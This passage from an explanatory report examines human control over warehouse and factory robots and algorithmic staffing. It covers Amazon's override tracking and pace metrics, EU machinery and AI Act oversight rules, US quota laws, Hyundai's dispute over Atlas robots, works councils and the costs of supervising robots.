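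That question points to a weakness in such software. Pereira and colleagues found that scheduling models usually treat workers as interchangeable and assume that each works at a fixed speed, regardless of fatigue or strain. But the manager's remark shows that leaving the choice to managers is also risky, because judging people by age and size can be both inaccurate and unfair.

凤凰网's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Business Insider report, says Amazon complained in internal documents that some sites kept more staff than they needed and hid working hours by editing time records. The company argued that good recommendations are not enough, because manual changes and old habits weaken even the best model. It began to track overrides more closely, and one planning document called "hard enforcement" the "end goal for 2026".

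Amazon rejects the premise of the story. It says it is testing the tools at a few US sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations come from an early planning document. The documents therefore show what some people at Amazon wanted, but not what the company has put into practice.

Neither side's complaints show whose staffing decisions were better. According to another document, Amazon cannot measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly true, because if managers reject the recommendations they dislike, nobody sees what those recommendations would have achieved. But Amazon could keep the override and still test the algorithm by enforcing its recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers decide on the others, much as Alibaba assigned orders at random. If managers did better in sudden rushes and the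 software did better on ordinary days, Amazon would know when to rely on each.

Even without enforcement, finding time to review recommendations is a problem. A check every three minutes means 200 checks in a ten-hour shift. If half of them produced a recommendation and a manager spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take more than three hours of her shift, so she would probably approve most recommendations unread.

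If staffing moves were enforced, the manager would carry out assignments much as her pickers do. It would then be unfair to hold her responsible for a late shipment that resulted from a move she could not refuse.

### Pace, stops and injuries

For people on the floor, who sets the pace matters at least as much as who decides the tasks. After investigating Amazon, the US Senate committee responsible for health and labour (HELP) says that the company tracks two measures daily: "takt time", the time within which a worker has to complete each task, and "time off task", the time in which the system registers no work. The committee also says that Amazon disciplines people for working too slowly.

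Workers who stop for a good reason still do worse on these measures. Suppose a picker has a target of 300 items an hour and spots broken glass on a shelf. If she spends two minutes reporting it, she falls ten items behind. Unless someone enters the reason, the system records the same gap as it would if she had been looking at her phone. She may therefore decide not to stop, even if she has every right to.

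In its interim report, the Senate HELP Committee says that Amazon requires people to work faster, longer and on additional shifts when orders rise during its Prime Day sale and the holiday season. One worker said a site that normally handled 60,000 packages a day received 120,000. Another said people at her facility had to work consecutive twelve-hour shifts with seven hours between them. These accounts may not be typical, but mandatory extra shifts are company policy.

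Robots can make such work safer by removing walking and heavy lifting, but they can also make it more repetitive. If a picker used to spend half her time walking and a robot now brings the shelves to her, she can make twice as many reaches in an hour at the same speed. The MIT researchers link the long-term pressure of keeping pace with robots at Amazon to physical strain and serious accidents and injuries. In their account, the cause is the pace of work around the robots. A robot's stop circuit doesn't protect workers from that pace, but lower targets or more breaks might.

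To tell how much of the harm comes from pace, researchers would need to compare injury rates at sites with similar robots but different targets. Comparing sites with robots to sites without them mixes the effect of pace with the effect of the robots.

### Better jobs or leftover tasks

Optimists expect robots to take over the drudgery and people to move to better work. Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that robots suit tedious, dirty and dangerous jobs, while people handle judgement calls and unexpected events. Gombolay and colleagues cite a news report that warehouse robots made work more pleasant because people no longer had to fetch products from the shelves. The MIT researchers expect experienced pickers to become technicians who monitor a fleet, or managers who train new staff.

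The pessimistic view is that people keep the tasks robots can't yet do, under tighter direction. A robot may be able to carry a shelf but not pick a mug out of a crowded compartment, so a person stands at a station and picks mugs all day. The MIT researchers acknowledge that systems that light up the right compartment demand less of workers, who follow the cue and no longer use their experience. Workers interviewed for the BloombergQuint article said they felt like cogs in a machine.

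Both views can be true of the same building. The technician who looks after the robots may have a more interesting job than any picker had, while the remaining pickers have a duller one. *Boundary Crossings* (2019) found that cobots at three car-industry companies displaced workers' agency in some respects and enhanced or expanded it in others. How each workplace was organised also affected the outcome. This suggests that employers have a choice about what happens to the jobs around a robot.

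The optimistic view is a claim about individual workers, though, and there is little evidence for it. Good data on the jobs that displaced warehouse workers moved into is hard to find. The MIT article says that pickers can become technicians but doesn't say how many have. Amazon still needs many workers and plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*), but hiring totals don't show what happened to earlier workers.

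Most pickers probably can't move up within the same site. Suppose 50 robots do the work of 50 pickers, one person supervises the robots and two repair them. Even if the company fills all three jobs with pickers, 47 people need other work. Some may find it if the business grows, and it may be better or worse than picking. To find out, someone would have to follow the same workers for several years and record their pay, hours, injuries and how much they could decide for themselves.

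### What a decision right needs

A company can give a worker the right to refuse or change an assignment, or to stop the work, and still make that right useless. Four things determine whether she can use it.

She needs *information* before the decision takes effect. The trainees who led the robot could see the next order in advance, and they made fewer errors under pressure. A staffing recommendation should likewise come with its reason. If the screen shows "Packing is 400 parcels behind", a manager can check whether that is still true, but if it shows only an instruction to move four people, she can only obey or guess.

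A person who approves the software's decisions needs time to think, and the system needs a sensible default if she doesn't respond. Small, reversible changes can go ahead, but the software should wait for her approval of larger ones, such as emptying a whole area. A plant also has to limit the number of decisions it sends to each person.

Workers need to be able to make reasonable stops and overrides without being penalised. When a picker reports a hazard, the time it takes should not count against her target. A manager who keeps two extra people in a busy area should not automatically be marked down for labour hours. Not every override needs this protection. For example, a supervisor can talk to a packer who always takes the largest box because it is easier. But one mistaken stop should not count against a worker, or she will hesitate the next time, when she may be right.

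Finally, she needs *a record that is read* by someone who can change the software. The packer could tap one of a few reasons, such as "item damaged" or "box too small". At Alibaba's rate of 5.8%, a site that packs 10,000 parcels a day would record 580 departures. Nobody could investigate each one, but a weekly count by reason and product would soon show if a certain mug never fits its box. Someone should then correct the box size and tell the packers, so they know it was worth reporting.

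Pereira and colleagues found that workers almost never take part in the automated adjustments that affect their tasks and workloads. Managers can use a record of past overrides to restrict future ones, as the Amazon planning documents suggest. The company should therefore decide in advance who may see the record and whether it can count in a worker's appraisal. A collective agreement can make those rules harder to withdraw.

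Workers may be afraid to depart from bad instructions, so a low number of overrides doesn't prove that the instructions are good. A site can test for this by occasionally planting a harmless error, as it does to test a supervisor's attention, such as telling packers to use a box that is plainly too small. If they struggle with it for several minutes before taking another, managers should ask them why.

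## What laws and collective agreements require

An employer that lets workers stop a robot or refuse an assignment can usually withdraw that permission, but this is harder if a law or a collective agreement (a contract between an employer and a union) guarantees it. Some of these laws and agreements require that a person can intervene while a robot runs. Others protect jobs or give workers a say before the robot arrives. Job protection and consultation don't guarantee that anyone can correct the robot, and a plant could dismiss almost everyone while still giving the one remaining supervisor full control.

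### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has some of the most detailed rules on human control of robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then manufacturers follow the 2006 directive it replaces. It binds the companies that make, import and sell machines. An employer has to comply as a manufacturer only if it builds a robot for its own use or makes certain changes that affect a robot's safety.

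Nearly every machine needs an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The stop must act "without creating additional risks", and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. A button that simply cuts a humanoid's power would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

Autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement, must also have a *supervisory function* "where relevant". This function lets a person at a distance receive information and alerts, and give a few orders, through a device. The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and the machine "shall not be able to operate" unless the function is active. A warehouse robot or a walking humanoid would normally fall under this rule, but an arm bolted to the floor would not.

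The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, because the Regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance". The system has to alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention. This puts her on the loop, but she depends on the machine to detect these situations. The Regulation sets no limit on how many machines she may supervise.

The supervisory function must also limit the supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. A remote assistant's instruction to set a bent bracket aside falls outside those limits, so a manufacturer would presumably have to provide a separate control for it. Other rules cover remote driving and require the robot to stop automatically when it receives no valid signal within a set time.

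The function may allow its actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, this restriction covers the remote stop, so a supervisor relying on a camera could not stop the machine remotely if the camera failed. People near the robot could still use the emergency stop.

The Regulation also requires designers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles such as "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a work rate set by the machine. These principles fit the evidence on vigilance well. But manufacturers must also limit the need for operators to intervene, so operators get less practice at intervening. A plant can reconcile the two aims with drills and manual work, but the Regulation doesn't require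 either.

Manufacturers usually show that they meet such general requirements by following a European standard. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a European project to write one for robots that have to balance, which began in January 2026 and is based on the ISO draft. Until that standard exists, each manufacturer has to make its own case that a legged robot is safe.

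### Robots that change after sale

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to maintain its inherent safety.

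The last rule requires more than a stop button, because somebody must be able to change what the machine does. But its purpose is safety, so it doesn't entitle a worker to correct a robot that keeps putting good brackets in the wrong bin without endangering anyone. It also doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction, so an engineer at the supplier might be enough.

Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators, in a way they can understand, "what it is going to do and why". A robot with a planner might satisfy this by listing its steps in words. The list would show a worker which part the robot plans to pick up, but not how close its elbow will come to her.

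The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which robots these rules cover. A robot that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly qualifies. There is more doubt about the more common case of a robot whose model learned before sale and changes only when the supplier sends a new version. A manufacturer could argue that such a model doesn't evolve by itself, while a regulator could reply that its behaviour came from learning and keeps changing. The duties to explain planned actions and to allow correction at all times depend on whether the robot counts as self-evolving.

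Under another rule, a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan may be a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and therefore requires new protection. The company that makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties. If a plant retrained a humanoid to carry loads that the manufacturer never intended, and the robot then needed extra guards, the plant would probably have to assess it again. A routine update that the manufacturer planned would not count, even if it changed how the robot moved. The machine has to log new versions of its safety software for five years, which helps an inspector find out later what was running but doesn't give a supervisor any power to refuse an update.

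### When the AI Act requires human oversight

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more explicit about human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

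Together, the two articles directly cover knowledge, a means of intervening, and authority, which are three of the four tests of control. They cover the fourth, time, only by implication, since nobody can effectively oversee something that happens too fast to follow.

However, most of this will not apply directly to robots. Under the original Act, AI in a machine was high-risk if it was a safety component or was itself the product, and if the law also required an outside body to assess the machine. A typical example is a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the definition and the treatment of machinery.

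The omnibus narrows what counts as a safety component. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify. A model that only loads brackets therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk class, even though it moves a heavy arm. A humanoid's balance model is harder to classify because its provider could describe it as automation, but it also keeps the robot from falling on someone.

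The omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same machine. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

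| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for AI in listed uses, including some management of workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in other products; deadline for the new machinery requirements |

For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation may apply without detailed requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full, and that manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

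The Commission will put the new requirements in the part of the Machinery Regulation that covers how companies design and build machines. That part can require a stop function or a clear display, but it is a less natural place to require employers to give the overseer training and authority, as Article 26 of the AI Act does. Unless the Commission or national governments deal with this separately, a plant could receive a robot that a person can override but assign its oversight to someone who isn't allowed to override it.

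Software that manages people remains under the AI Act. It counts as high-risk if it assigns tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates performance. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to these systems from December 2027, and employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using them. Software that sends the nearest worker to the next shelf may not count as high-risk, provided it doesn't also measure how fast people work.

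The omnibus weakened one protection for the first test, knowledge. Companies previously had to do what they could to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support staff in learning about it.

### What American law requires

The United States has no comparable federal law on human control of robots. Its main rule, the general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer can meet this duty by fencing a robot off, without giving anyone control over what it does.

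Consensus standards, which industry committees write and companies adopt voluntarily, add detail to the legal requirements. The American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, is the national version of ISO 10218. OSHA does not enforce it as a regulation, but can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. OSHA has less guidance of this kind to cite for a legged robot in an open aisle.

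In *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can’t Ignore with Humanoid Robots*, the law firm Foley & Lardner urges companies to settle who is responsible before a humanoid hurts someone. The site operator, the manufacturer and the integrator could each be accountable. The firm also asks who has the authority to approve changes to a robot's tasks and behaviour. A contract can settle this, but the worker beside the robot is not normally a party to it.

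In the United States, OSHA's lockout rule gives individual workers very strong control over machines, but only during maintenance. Each person who services a machine puts her own lock on its power supply, and normally nobody else may remove it, not even a manager. She has both the means and the authority to keep the machine still for as long as the repair takes.

Some US states restrict warehouse quotas. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. Time spent complying with safety laws counts as productive, so if a picker stops for two minutes to deal with broken glass as those laws require, the system may not treat her as idle. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. These laws protect a worker's time and,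 to some extent, her authority to stop, but they don't give her authority to direct the robots.

Attempts to require human decision-makers have been less successful. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have prevented employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as he had vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks. The truck bills concerned public roads, but they are examples of direct staffing rules. It is easy to check that an operator is in the cab but much harder to check that the operator is paying attention.

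### China's plans and Britain's call

China's industry ministry plans to introduce standards for humanoids, including mandatory ones on mechanical safety and ethical design, but these plans place no duties on manufacturers yet. Mandatory standards could eventually be stronger than American consensus standards because companies would have to follow them. Whether they would strengthen human control depends on what they require. A limit on contact force, for example, would not give anyone control over what the robot does.

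The broadest statement comes from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham was mainly concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction. His call creates no duties for factories, and "control" could mean anything from a government's power over a laboratory to a worker's power over a loading arm.

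British regulations from 1998 require employers to provide readily accessible emergency stops on work equipment where appropriate. In Northern Ireland, the EU Machinery Regulation will also apply from 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. A robot sold there may therefore need a supervisory function that the law doesn't require in Great Britain.

### The right to stop work

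Many countries protect workers who stop work because of danger. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to let workers act on their own if they face serious and imminent danger and cannot reach a superior. The employer may not penalise them for this unless they acted carelessly or negligently. China's Work Safety Law lets workers stop or leave in an emergency that directly threatens their safety, and employers may not cut their pay or dismiss them for it. The American rule is narrower. It protects workers who refuse a task in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but only if there is no time to get an inspection and they have, where possible, asked the employer to remove the danger.

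These rules help give workers the authority to stop a robot, which product laws mostly don't address, but they cover only danger to people. A worker who stops a robot because it is loading the wrong brackets normally has to rely on her employer's policy or a collective agreement.

### Hyundai's dispute over Atlas

In South Korea, Hyundai's union tried to gain control earlier, over whether humanoids could enter the plant at all. Hyundai plans to deploy Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, from 2028. In January 2026, the union told members in a letter that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The union expected the robots to bring "employment shocks".

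In June, more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Partial strikes followed in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years.

Sources disagree about how far the robots caused the strikes. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the July strike as the car industry's first over humanoids. Hyundai replied that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that Atlas would first arrive at an American plant in 2028, according to Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026). 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로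 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) lists disagreements over pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but doesn't mention robots. Lee (2026), however, in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls physical AI and robotics a key obstacle to a deal. Robots were most likely one serious issue in the dispute, along with money.

Hyundai and its union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. Hyundai promised to share its progress on new businesses and technologies with the union and to work with employees to respond to changes in manufacturing. It will hire 500 technical workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍성효, 2026) reports that the union and management agreed that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's competitiveness. It also reports that Hyundai's sister company Kia agreed separately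 with its union to respond jointly to industrial change and work towards secure employment.

Hyundai's union members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes. By then, each worker had been on strike for 60 hours. 헤럴드경제 미주판 gives industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and at least 2.3 trillion won in lost sales, about $1.7 billion at Lee's exchange rate.

None of the reported terms gives the union the veto it had demanded. Receiving regular information could help it prepare for negotiations before Atlas reaches Korean plants, and the strikes showed Hyundai what a dispute could cost. But the company promised few hires, equal to just over 1% of the union's membership, and it also plans to transfer many staff while it rebuilds production lines. The deal secures some jobs and consultation, but it doesn't specify what a worker beside an Atlas robot could see, stop or change.

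### Dockworkers and works councils

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won firmer limits on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new six-year contract in February 2025. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and workforce protections.

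This is much closer to the veto that Hyundai's union wanted, but its main purpose is to preserve jobs, and the requirement for "human interaction" is easy to meet. A person who clears one fault an hour interacts with a crane but may have no say in what it lifts next. The contract gives the union strong bargaining power over which machines are introduced. To give operators control over a running machine, the two sides would have to negotiate the operators' information, workload and powers as well as their number.

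In Germany, employees elect works councils to represent them at their workplace. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer has to inform and consult the council when planning new technical equipment, including the use of AI, but the council can't block a robot just because its members dislike it. If the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an outside expert's help as necessary, and the employer normally pays for it.

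A German works council has stronger rights when a device can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer then needs the council's agreement, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Robots that work outside fences usually have cameras and record every stop, so they will often trigger this right. In 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a council's attempt to use the same provision against ChatGPT, because employees used private accounts that the employer couldn't inspect. An employer that keeps a robot's recordings would find it hard to argue that it can't inspect the data.

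The right covers surveillance, but a council can use it to negotiate other conditions. For example, it might agree to the cameras if the employer promises not to use stop records in appraisals, limits the number of robots per supervisor, and lets workers reject a task. Such an agreement could cover all four tests. The law doesn't guarantee this, and many smaller German workplaces have no council.

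### Which tests the rules secure

The table matches the main rules to the four tests. A blank means that the rule doesn't secure the test directly.

| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Means | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Require that a person can intervene** | | | | |
| EU supervisory function | Yes | | Stop, start, move to safety | |
| EU correction of self-evolving machines | Planned actions, where relevant | | Yes, for safety | |
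| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | By implication | Yes | Yes |
| US lockout rule | | During maintenance | During maintenance | During maintenance |
| Right to stop in danger | | | | In serious danger |
| **Protect people in other ways** | | | | |
| US general duty | | | | |
| California quota law | Of quotas | For breaks and safety | | To take safety steps |
| **Protect jobs or consultation** | | | | |
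| Hyundai agreement | Of company plans | | | |
| US dockworkers' contract | | | | Collective, over new equipment |
| German works council rights | Of planned equipment | If negotiated | If negotiated | Collective, over monitoring |

Britain's call and China's planned standards are missing because they do not yet give anyone on a factory floor a new power.

These rules do least to ensure that supervisors have enough time. Even if a manufacturer gives a supervisor a full view of every robot and a stop control for each, her employer can put her in charge of so many robots that she can't use either properly. None of these rules by itself sets a maximum number of robots per person or a minimum time for a decision. A fixed maximum would be crude, since someone can supervise far more robots that fail once a day than robots that fail every 13 minutes. A limit on the share of each hour she spends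 on repairs would let her supervise more robots when they are more reliable.

### When required oversight becomes a formality

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that a company can comply by employing an overseer who has a screen, a stop button and a training certificate but stops looking closely because the robots almost never fail. Article 14 requires the system's provider to help overseers remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, but the experiments on automation bias found that training and instructions do not prevent overreliance. Having an overseer could even do harm, because a regulator might accept a robot it would otherwise have rejected, and the company would have someone to blame after an accident.

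This objection is serious, and strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. A law can require a driver in a truck, or a worker next to a crane, even if neither can prevent an accident.

Lawmakers can require forms of oversight that an inspector can test. An inspector can press the stop button and measure how long the robot takes to settle. She can ask a supervisor to reject a task and see whether the software allows it. She can also ask for the results of drills in which the plant deliberately introduced faulty parts, and for records of what happened to people who stopped the line. If supervisors miss most of the faulty parts in those drills, the plant has not provided effective oversight, even if its organisation chart shows that supervisors are in place.

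Some laws already treat a decision as automated even if a person has a token role in it. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. California's privacy regulations take a similar approach to software that makes important decisions about people, including how an employer assigns their work. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such software must comply from January 2027. Both examples show that a court or regulator can look at what the person does, although neither deals with robot arms.

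Removing the requirement would also leave workers worse off when they do notice a problem. A supervisor who is inattentive for most of a shift may still see a robot heading for a colleague, and she then needs a working stop button and permission to press it. The right to stop the robot can be worth having even if she uses it only once a year.

The reply depends on enforcement, though. Inspectors may check only that a name appears on the staffing plan, because testing attention takes more work. The Commission could help inspectors when it writes the new machinery requirements. For instance, it could require manufacturers to state how many robots one person can supervise under specified failure rates and repair times, and to publish the tests behind that number. An inspector could then compare that number with the number of robots on the supervisor's screen.

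## Whether it pays to keep people in charge

The law doesn't limit how many robots one person can supervise, so employers can choose the number largely by cost. Supervision is expensive if each robot needs its own person, but it costs very little per robot if one person looks after fifty. Approvals, stops and slow movement near people can cost much more than the supervisor, because they reduce the robot's output.

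### The cost per robot

The table assumes that a supervisor costs $30 an hour, a realistic round figure given that Amazon's average hourly wage in the United States is over $30, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion* (2025). *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* gives Agility's own figure of $10 to $25 an hour for its robot, Digit, and a wage of $20 an hour for an entry-level job at the Schaeffler plant. The table adds the costs of the supervisor and the robot, assuming that Agility's figure doesn't already include supervision.

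| Robots per supervisor | Supervision per robot-hour | Total per robot-hour | Saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $40.00 to $55.00 | |
| 5 | $6.00 | $16.00 to $31.00 | $24.00 |
| 50 | $0.60 | $10.60 to $25.60 | $5.40 |
| No supervisor | $0 | $10.00 to $25.00 | $0.60 |

A Digit robot with its own supervisor costs at least twice the entry-level wage, so a company has a strong reason to assign more robots to each supervisor, as far as the robots' reliability allows. Once one person supervises 50 robots, removing that person saves only 2% to 6% of the total cost. For a parcel robot that makes 1,300 picks an hour, that saving is less than a twentieth of a cent per parcel.

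Supervision becomes relatively more expensive as robots get cheaper. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) gives a long-term target of $2 to $3 an hour for Digit. At that price, 60 cents an hour for supervision would add 20% to 30% to the robot's cost. Giving the supervisor 200 robots would reduce this to 15 cents per robot, a noticeable saving for the plant. Robots this cheap are probably some years away. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* puts today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 each and estimates the price has to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before humanoids can compete widely with human labour.

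### When an approval costs more than the supervisor

A robot that waits for approval produces nothing. The waiting costs

approvals per hour × delay per approval in hours × cost of an idle hour.

Suppose one person supervises 50 robots, and each robot needs her approval twice an hour, for instance before it starts a new batch. She takes 20 seconds on average to decide. The 100 decisions take 33 minutes of her hour, and some requests have to wait while she handles others. The queue formula used earlier for repairs gives an average delay of 45 seconds, including her decision. Each robot loses 90 seconds an hour, or 2.5% of its time.

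Her wage comes to 60 cents per robot-hour, so the waiting costs more than she does once an idle hour costs more than

$0.60 / 0.025 = $24.

A Digit working by itself is close to this point if the only cost of an idle hour is the robot itself. But if the robot feeds a production line that loses $1,000 for every hour it is stopped, waiting costs $25 per robot-hour, more than 40 times what the supervisor's wage does.

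A company has better ways to respond than dropping the approvals. The robot can request approval for the next batch while it is still working on the current one, so it doesn't have to wait. A small stock of finished parts can keep the line running through a 45-second delay. A second supervisor sharing the queue would cut the average delay to about 22 seconds. She would add another 60 cents per robot-hour, which is worth paying once an idle hour costs more than about $46.

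Stopping the line is also expensive, but it can be worth doing on weak evidence. A five-minute stop on the $1,000-an-hour line costs $83. If a collision would do $10,000 of damage, stopping saves money even if only one stop in 100 prevents a collision. A manager who reprimands workers after each false alarm would probably lose money, apart from the danger to people.

Slowing robots down near people can cost more than either. Suppose a robot spends 20 seconds of its 60-second cycle moving through a space it shares with workers. If it has to slow from 1 metre per second to 0.42 there, as the arm in Svarny and colleagues' experiment did, the cycle takes 88 seconds and output falls by almost a third. If the robot costs $20 an hour to run, making up the output lost in each hour costs about $9 in extra robot time. This gives companies a reason to move people away from robots, but not to remove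 supervisors, because a supervisor in a control room doesn't slow a robot down.

### Factories that run unattended

Some factories already work for long periods with nobody on the production floor. The industry calls this "lights-out" manufacturing, because machines don't need lighting. The best-known example is a factory run by the Japanese robot maker FANUC, where robots build other robots. According to AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), the factory has operated this way since 2001, makes about 50 robots a day, and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

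People still do a good deal of work there. Industrial Automation India lists preventive maintenance, high-level programming and supervision of the robots as human tasks. Others spent decades preparing the factory, starting in the 1980s according to a FANUC manager in Machine Design's *Barely There*. During an unattended run, people take no part in individual steps, but they have already decided what the factory makes, how each machine does it and when the run ends.

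FANUC's conditions are unusually favourable. Standard Bots' *Lights-out manufacturing in 2026* attributes the long runs partly to standardised equipment. FANUC also designs the product, so it knows every part in advance and can change one that a robot finds hard to grip. Phones suit this kind of production for similar reasons, and Xiaomi says its phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing can run around the clock without production workers. But a company that can automate one product almost completely may still need people for another. In Xiaomi's car factory, humanoids placing nuts were still failing in about one attempt in 50 by July 2026.

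Fully unattended plants are rare, even in manufacturing. TWI, a British engineering research organisation, suggests this may be because people are still best at solving problems as they arise. AMT considers it more realistic for most manufacturers to run single processes, such as plastic moulding, unattended.

A warehouse has much less control over what it handles. Suppliers change their packaging without warning, and a customer may order a mug and a tennis ball together. In *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, Church describes Amazon engineers watching videos of their robots squeezing yoghurt pouches too hard and knocking ten shampoo bottles off a shelf while picking one.

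Parts of a warehouse do meet these conditions. Robots can move shelves and bins of a standard size without knowing much about their contents. Packing makes varied goods more uniform, and a labelled box is easier to handle than a loose tennis ball. At Amazon's most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, people barely touch an item again once it is in a package. But at its large fulfilment centre in Delaware, robots bring packages to the dock and a person loads them onto the truck, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. Unattended operation is therefore likely to spread through warehouses one process at a time.

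### Amazon's hiring plans

In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about automation. According to the reprint in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Executives told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

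These figures refer mainly to jobs that Amazon would never create, not to dismissals. But some existing sites would shrink. Amazon was refitting a warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, that had about 4,000 workers. An internal analysis projected that after the refit it would process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer employees. Amazon planned to reduce the workforce by not replacing people who left, and according to the documents, the site would rely more on temporary staff.

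Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the view of one group and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It said the final number of staff at Stone Mountain could change and some refitted sites would employ more people. Its head of operations, Udit Madan, argued that Amazon uses savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as in rural delivery depots.

Results since then fit the plan but don't prove that it is working. Amazon reported selling 15% more units in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with only 1% more employees. In the second quarter, unit sales rose 17% and staff 3%, but the Prime Day sale had moved into that quarter, so the first is a better guide. The employee count covers all countries and includes office and cloud-computing staff, so job cuts there could hide growth in warehouses. It also leaves out contractors and temporary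 workers. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in 2026, up from 250,000 a year earlier. Relying more on temporary staff could weaken human control, because new workers know less about the robots and may be less willing to stop one.

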